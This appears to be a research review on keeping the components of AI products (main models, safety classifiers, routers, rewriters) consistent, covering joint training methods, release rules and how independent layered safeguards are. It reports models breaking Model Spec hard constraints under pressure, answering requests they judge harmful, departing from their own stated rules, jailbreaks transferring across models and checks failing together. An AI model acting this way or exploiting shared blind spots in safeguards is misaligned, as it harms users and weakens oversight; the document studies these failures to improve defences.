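In a product, the main model has usually learned the standard in training, while a policy-reading classifier is given it at run time. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar arrangement with the same model in both roles. Each model answered prompts written to probe its developer's published principles, then judged its own answers against them. Anthropic's model judged 82% of its answers compliant, OpenAI's 76% and Google's 64%.

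Some of the failures came from the wording of the Model Spec. One statement called for generic advice and a disclaimer in emergencies, so when models explained how to perform CPR, the judges marked the answers as breaches, even though CPR was needed. A classifier that blocked answers based on such verdicts would follow the statement's wording but defeat its purpose.

A company's own model does not necessarily follow the company's document best. *BMMS* (2026) put models under pressure to break the hard constraints in OpenAI's Model Spec. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 broke them at a rate of 31.7%, compared with 22.0% and 23.2% for two models with no connection to the document.

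The shared policy may be inconsistent. Zhang and colleagues compared scenarios where five OpenAI models gave very different answers with scenarios where they gave similar ones. All five broke OpenAI's Model Spec in 9.7% of the first group and 0.7% of the second. On closer reading, the researchers found principles that contradicted each other or allowed several interpretations. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026) looks for such defects directly in the text. If two components disagree, the developer should check the policy before retraining either one.

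### Training the components together

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is a common way to train a single model. It uses pairs of answers to the same request, one preferred and one rejected, and makes the preferred answer more probable relative to a frozen copy of the original model. *Aligning Compound AI Systems via System-level DPO* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2025) extends DPO to systems with several components.

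They represent the system as a directed graph without loops. Each node is a piece of text or an image, and arrows show what each component used to produce it. Take a request x, a rewriter that turns it into a prompt y, and an image model that turns the prompt into a picture z. The probability of the whole result is

p(y, z | x) = p₁(y | x) · p₂(z | y)

Someone compares two finished pictures. Let w mark the preferred picture and the prompt behind it, l the rejected ones, and p° the frozen copies. Each component has a margin, which measures how far training has moved it towards its part of the preferred result:

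m₁ = log[p₁(y_w | x) / p₁°(y_w | x)] − log[p₁(y_l | x) / p₁°(y_l | x)]

m₂ = log[p₂(z_w | y_w) / p₂°(z_w | y_w)] − log[p₂(z_l | y_l) / p₂°(z_l | y_l)]

loss = −log σ(β(m₁ + m₂)), with σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The constant β sets how strongly the margins affect the loss. Before training, both margins are 0 and the loss is 0.69. If β is 0.5 and training raises the rewriter's margin to 0.4 and the image model's to 1.2, the loss falls to 0.37.

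One judgement about the picture can train both models, without anyone grading the prompt, because the logarithm turns the product of their probabilities into a sum and each model's weights affect only its own margin. But if the image model drew a good picture in spite of a bad prompt, the loss reinforces the bad prompt too. These errors should average out over many varied pairs, and Wang and colleagues' proof that the method learns the right preferences assumes that any combination of prompt and picture can appear in the training data.

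Most existing preference data contains only requests and final answers. For such data, a second version of the method generates a few likely intermediate texts and adds up the probabilities of reaching the final answer through each.

One experiment asked a language model and an image model for three pictures in which some quality, such as brightness, steadily increased.

| Set-up | Sequences in the right order |
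|---|---|
| Before joint training | 32% |
| Only the image model trained | 38% |
| Only the language model trained | 65% |
| Best of four attempts, no training | 67% |
| Both trained together | 73% |

Joint training did best, but choosing the best of four attempts without training came close. The same automatic scorer picked the training examples and judged the results, so some of the gain may reflect the scorer's quirks.

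The second experiment compares joint and separate training more directly. One small chat model drafted an answer and another refined it. Evaluators compared the final answers with the preferred answers in a public dataset. The jointly trained pair won 19.8% of the time, the separately trained pair 16.6%, and the untrained pair 12.8%. With 193 test questions, the advantage over separate training is about six questions, which could easily be chance.

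Training that pair took only about 30 hours on one high-end processor, but each model had just 1.8 billion parameters. The developer must also be able to train every component it wants to improve, which rules out most models rented from another company. Wang and colleagues do not cover products that choose their components while running, as routers do, and leave those to future work.

Wu, Sarthi and colleagues (2025), in *Optimas*, give each component its own local reward, a learned score for its output. The method works like this:

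1. Take two possible outputs from one component and run the rest of the system on each, several times if the results vary.
2. Train the local reward to prefer the output that led to the better final score.
3. Improve the component against its local reward, by changing its prompt, settings or weights.
4. Keep the change only if the whole system scores higher on a small validation set.
5. Update the local rewards, because a change to one component alters what the others should do.

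*Optimas* beat the best competing method by an average of 11.9% across five tasks. On questions that required several documents, it raised the F1 score from 33.8% to 50.5%. It used the equivalent of about 700 runs of the whole system per task.

The local rewards correctly predicted which of two outputs would help the system 78% of the time. GPT-4o, given twenty examples, was right 49.5% of the time, which is about chance. Even a capable judge may therefore be unable to tell much about a component's effect on the product by inspecting its output.

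Wu and colleagues also found that one local reward had learned to favour short outputs because the final score rewarded concise answers. If a health assistant's final score did the same, every component could learn to drop the advice to call a pharmacist, which would make the components consistent with one another but worse for the user. Neither joint method has been shown to make components agree about what to refuse or disclose, since both studies measured the quality of results.

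### One model in several roles

A developer can instead use one model for several jobs, with different instructions for each. The main model might also write the suggestions, summarise the conversation and check its own answer. This removes differences in training data and update dates, and leaves fewer models to test.

A developer can use one model for several stages without removing any of them. Removing stages may hurt performance. In Wu and colleagues' tests, a single model that answered the multi-document questions directly scored 21.6%, while an untuned system with several components scored 33.8%.

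A good main model can be a decent classifier. GPT-5 Thinking scored 43.2% on OpenAI's multi-policy test, just below the two much smaller specialised models. But specialising a model as a classifier can make it a worse chatbot. When OpenAI tested the smaller safeguard model as a chatbot, a use OpenAI advises against, the model resisted users' attempts to override its standing instructions 51.2% of the time, compared with 63.9% for the model it came from.

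Sharing weights doesn't guarantee consistent behaviour. *Prefix Probing* (2025) found that for about 5% of harmful prompts, a model judged the request harmful when asked to assess it but gave a harmful answer when asked to respond. Mittal (2026), in *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, asked four models to state their safety rules and tested whether they followed them. OpenAI's o4-mini behaved as its stated rules predicted 80% of the time, and Llama-3.3-70B did so only 25% of the time. These were older models, and Mittal counted most substantial replies without a stock refusal phrase as complying with the request, which may exaggerate the gap.

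Using the main model everywhere is expensive because some checks run on every message. It probably suits jobs close to the model's normal work, such as writing suggestions and memories. It makes less sense for a router, which exists to avoid running a large model when a small one will do. A jailbreak that works on the model when it writes a response may also work when the same model checks one.

### Rules for releasing a change

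None of these methods keeps components consistent after somebody changes one. A sensible release rule is to rerun the whole-product tests whenever any component or its instructions change. *Optimas* already works this way, rejecting an improvement to one component if the system's score doesn't rise. The tests have to cover more than the behaviour somebody meant to change. Anthropic's instruction to Claude to be brief passed weeks of testing before broader tests revealed the harm it did.

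A developer needs more test prompts to catch smaller problems. An 80% chance of detecting a rise in failures from 1% to 2% takes about 2,300 prompts for each version. Testing six components that each change once a month would require about 166,000 answers a year from the new versions. The developer could afford to grade that many answers automatically, but not to have people read them all.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that models used as graders overrate models less accurate than themselves, especially ones from the same company, because they mark as correct the mistakes they would make themselves. A developer should therefore check its grader against human labels and not rely only on its own models for grading.

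Each component's standard also needs a named owner who can delay a release. The owner would record which parts of the main policy apply, which version the component follows and which departures are deliberate. Somebody also has to be responsible for how the components work together, or the suggestion team and the safety team can each approve changes that leave the product suggesting questions it won't answer. This advice is based on incidents and common sense, because there seems to be no study comparing companies with and without such owners.

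OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, organises the company's safeguards around the stages of a model's life, from research through internal use to public release. Changes outside the model also need to trigger the rules for components, because an edited instruction or a rebuilt search index can change the product.

Finally, the product should show users when a different model answers. Anthropic labels Claude's fallback responses, so this is practical. A label may help an attacker find out what triggers a classifier, so a company could reasonably name the model without giving the exact reason for the switch.

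### How different should the components be?

Most of these methods make components more alike, which may weaken layered safety. Dung and Mai argue that no single technique is dependable enough to use alone, so developers need several that don't all fail together. If a company trains its main model and both its safety checks on the same preferences, all three may make the same mistake and approve a harmful request.

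The argument for using similar components is that disagreement between them affects users every day, through needless refusals and answers that change with the model. Buying a classifier from another company makes the components more varied, but it also brings in that company's policy. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) found that the classifier WildGuard-7B fitted one public test set well but was too strict for another that reflected a different policy.

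A compromise is to share the standard but keep the models, data and methods diverse. Layered checks need to agree about harmless messages and have different blind spots for harmful ones, and the hope is that this compromise achieves both.

Evidence suggests that using models from different companies isn't enough to prevent shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On one set of multiple-choice questions, the average was 60%, compared with 33% by chance. Coming from the same company raised agreement by only about 2 percentage points, after allowing for accuracy. On a larger set of open models, a shared company added about 7 points and a shared architecture about 8, to a base of around 40%. A developer that switches supplier removes only these additions, so most of the overlap remains. Since more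 accurate models share more errors, the problem may grow as models improve.

These figures show how often two models make the same mistake when both are wrong, but layered safety depends on how often both are wrong at once. Still, other work also suggests that different models can fail together. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* reports that attacks developed against one model work on others to the extent that the models share structure. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) adds that models from different sources can share training data, design choices and evaluation methods, which makes it hard to ensure that they are independent.

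A developer may gain more from giving its checks different evidence to examine than from buying them from different companies. The request check and picture check for ChatGPT's images both come from OpenAI, yet their misses were almost independent. This result covers only one product and one kind of content.

Sharing a standard also creates a risk that the components will fail together. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* describes an experiment in which Knight and Leveson had programmers independently write software to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their errors were independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the same hard cases. A gap in the specification is worse, because even perfect compliance reproduces it. If a health policy covers drug interactions but omits herbal supplements, every component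 that follows it could miss the danger of combining warfarin and ginkgo. The compromise therefore needs at least one check that doesn't start from the policy, such as people who look for harm in real conversations and report what the policy left out.

Nobody seems to have tested the compromise as a whole, and strong safeguards are hard to study because they rarely fail. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tried to measure how often several defences failed together, but one of them blocked 96% of the attacks, which left too few misses for a useful comparison. If two checks each miss 1% of harmful requests independently, a test needs 100,000 such requests to produce about ten joint misses. According to *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026), the closest earlier study covered seven defences but tested them on only one model and against one attacker.

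Researchers could test the compromise directly by building four versions of the same product, combining either shared or separate policies with either similar or different models behind the checks. They would count contradictions on harmless requests and joint misses on harmful ones. If the compromise is right, sharing the policy should reduce contradictions without increasing joint misses, and using different models should reduce joint misses without bringing the contradictions back. A third comparison could vary only what each check sees, which the image results suggest may matter most.
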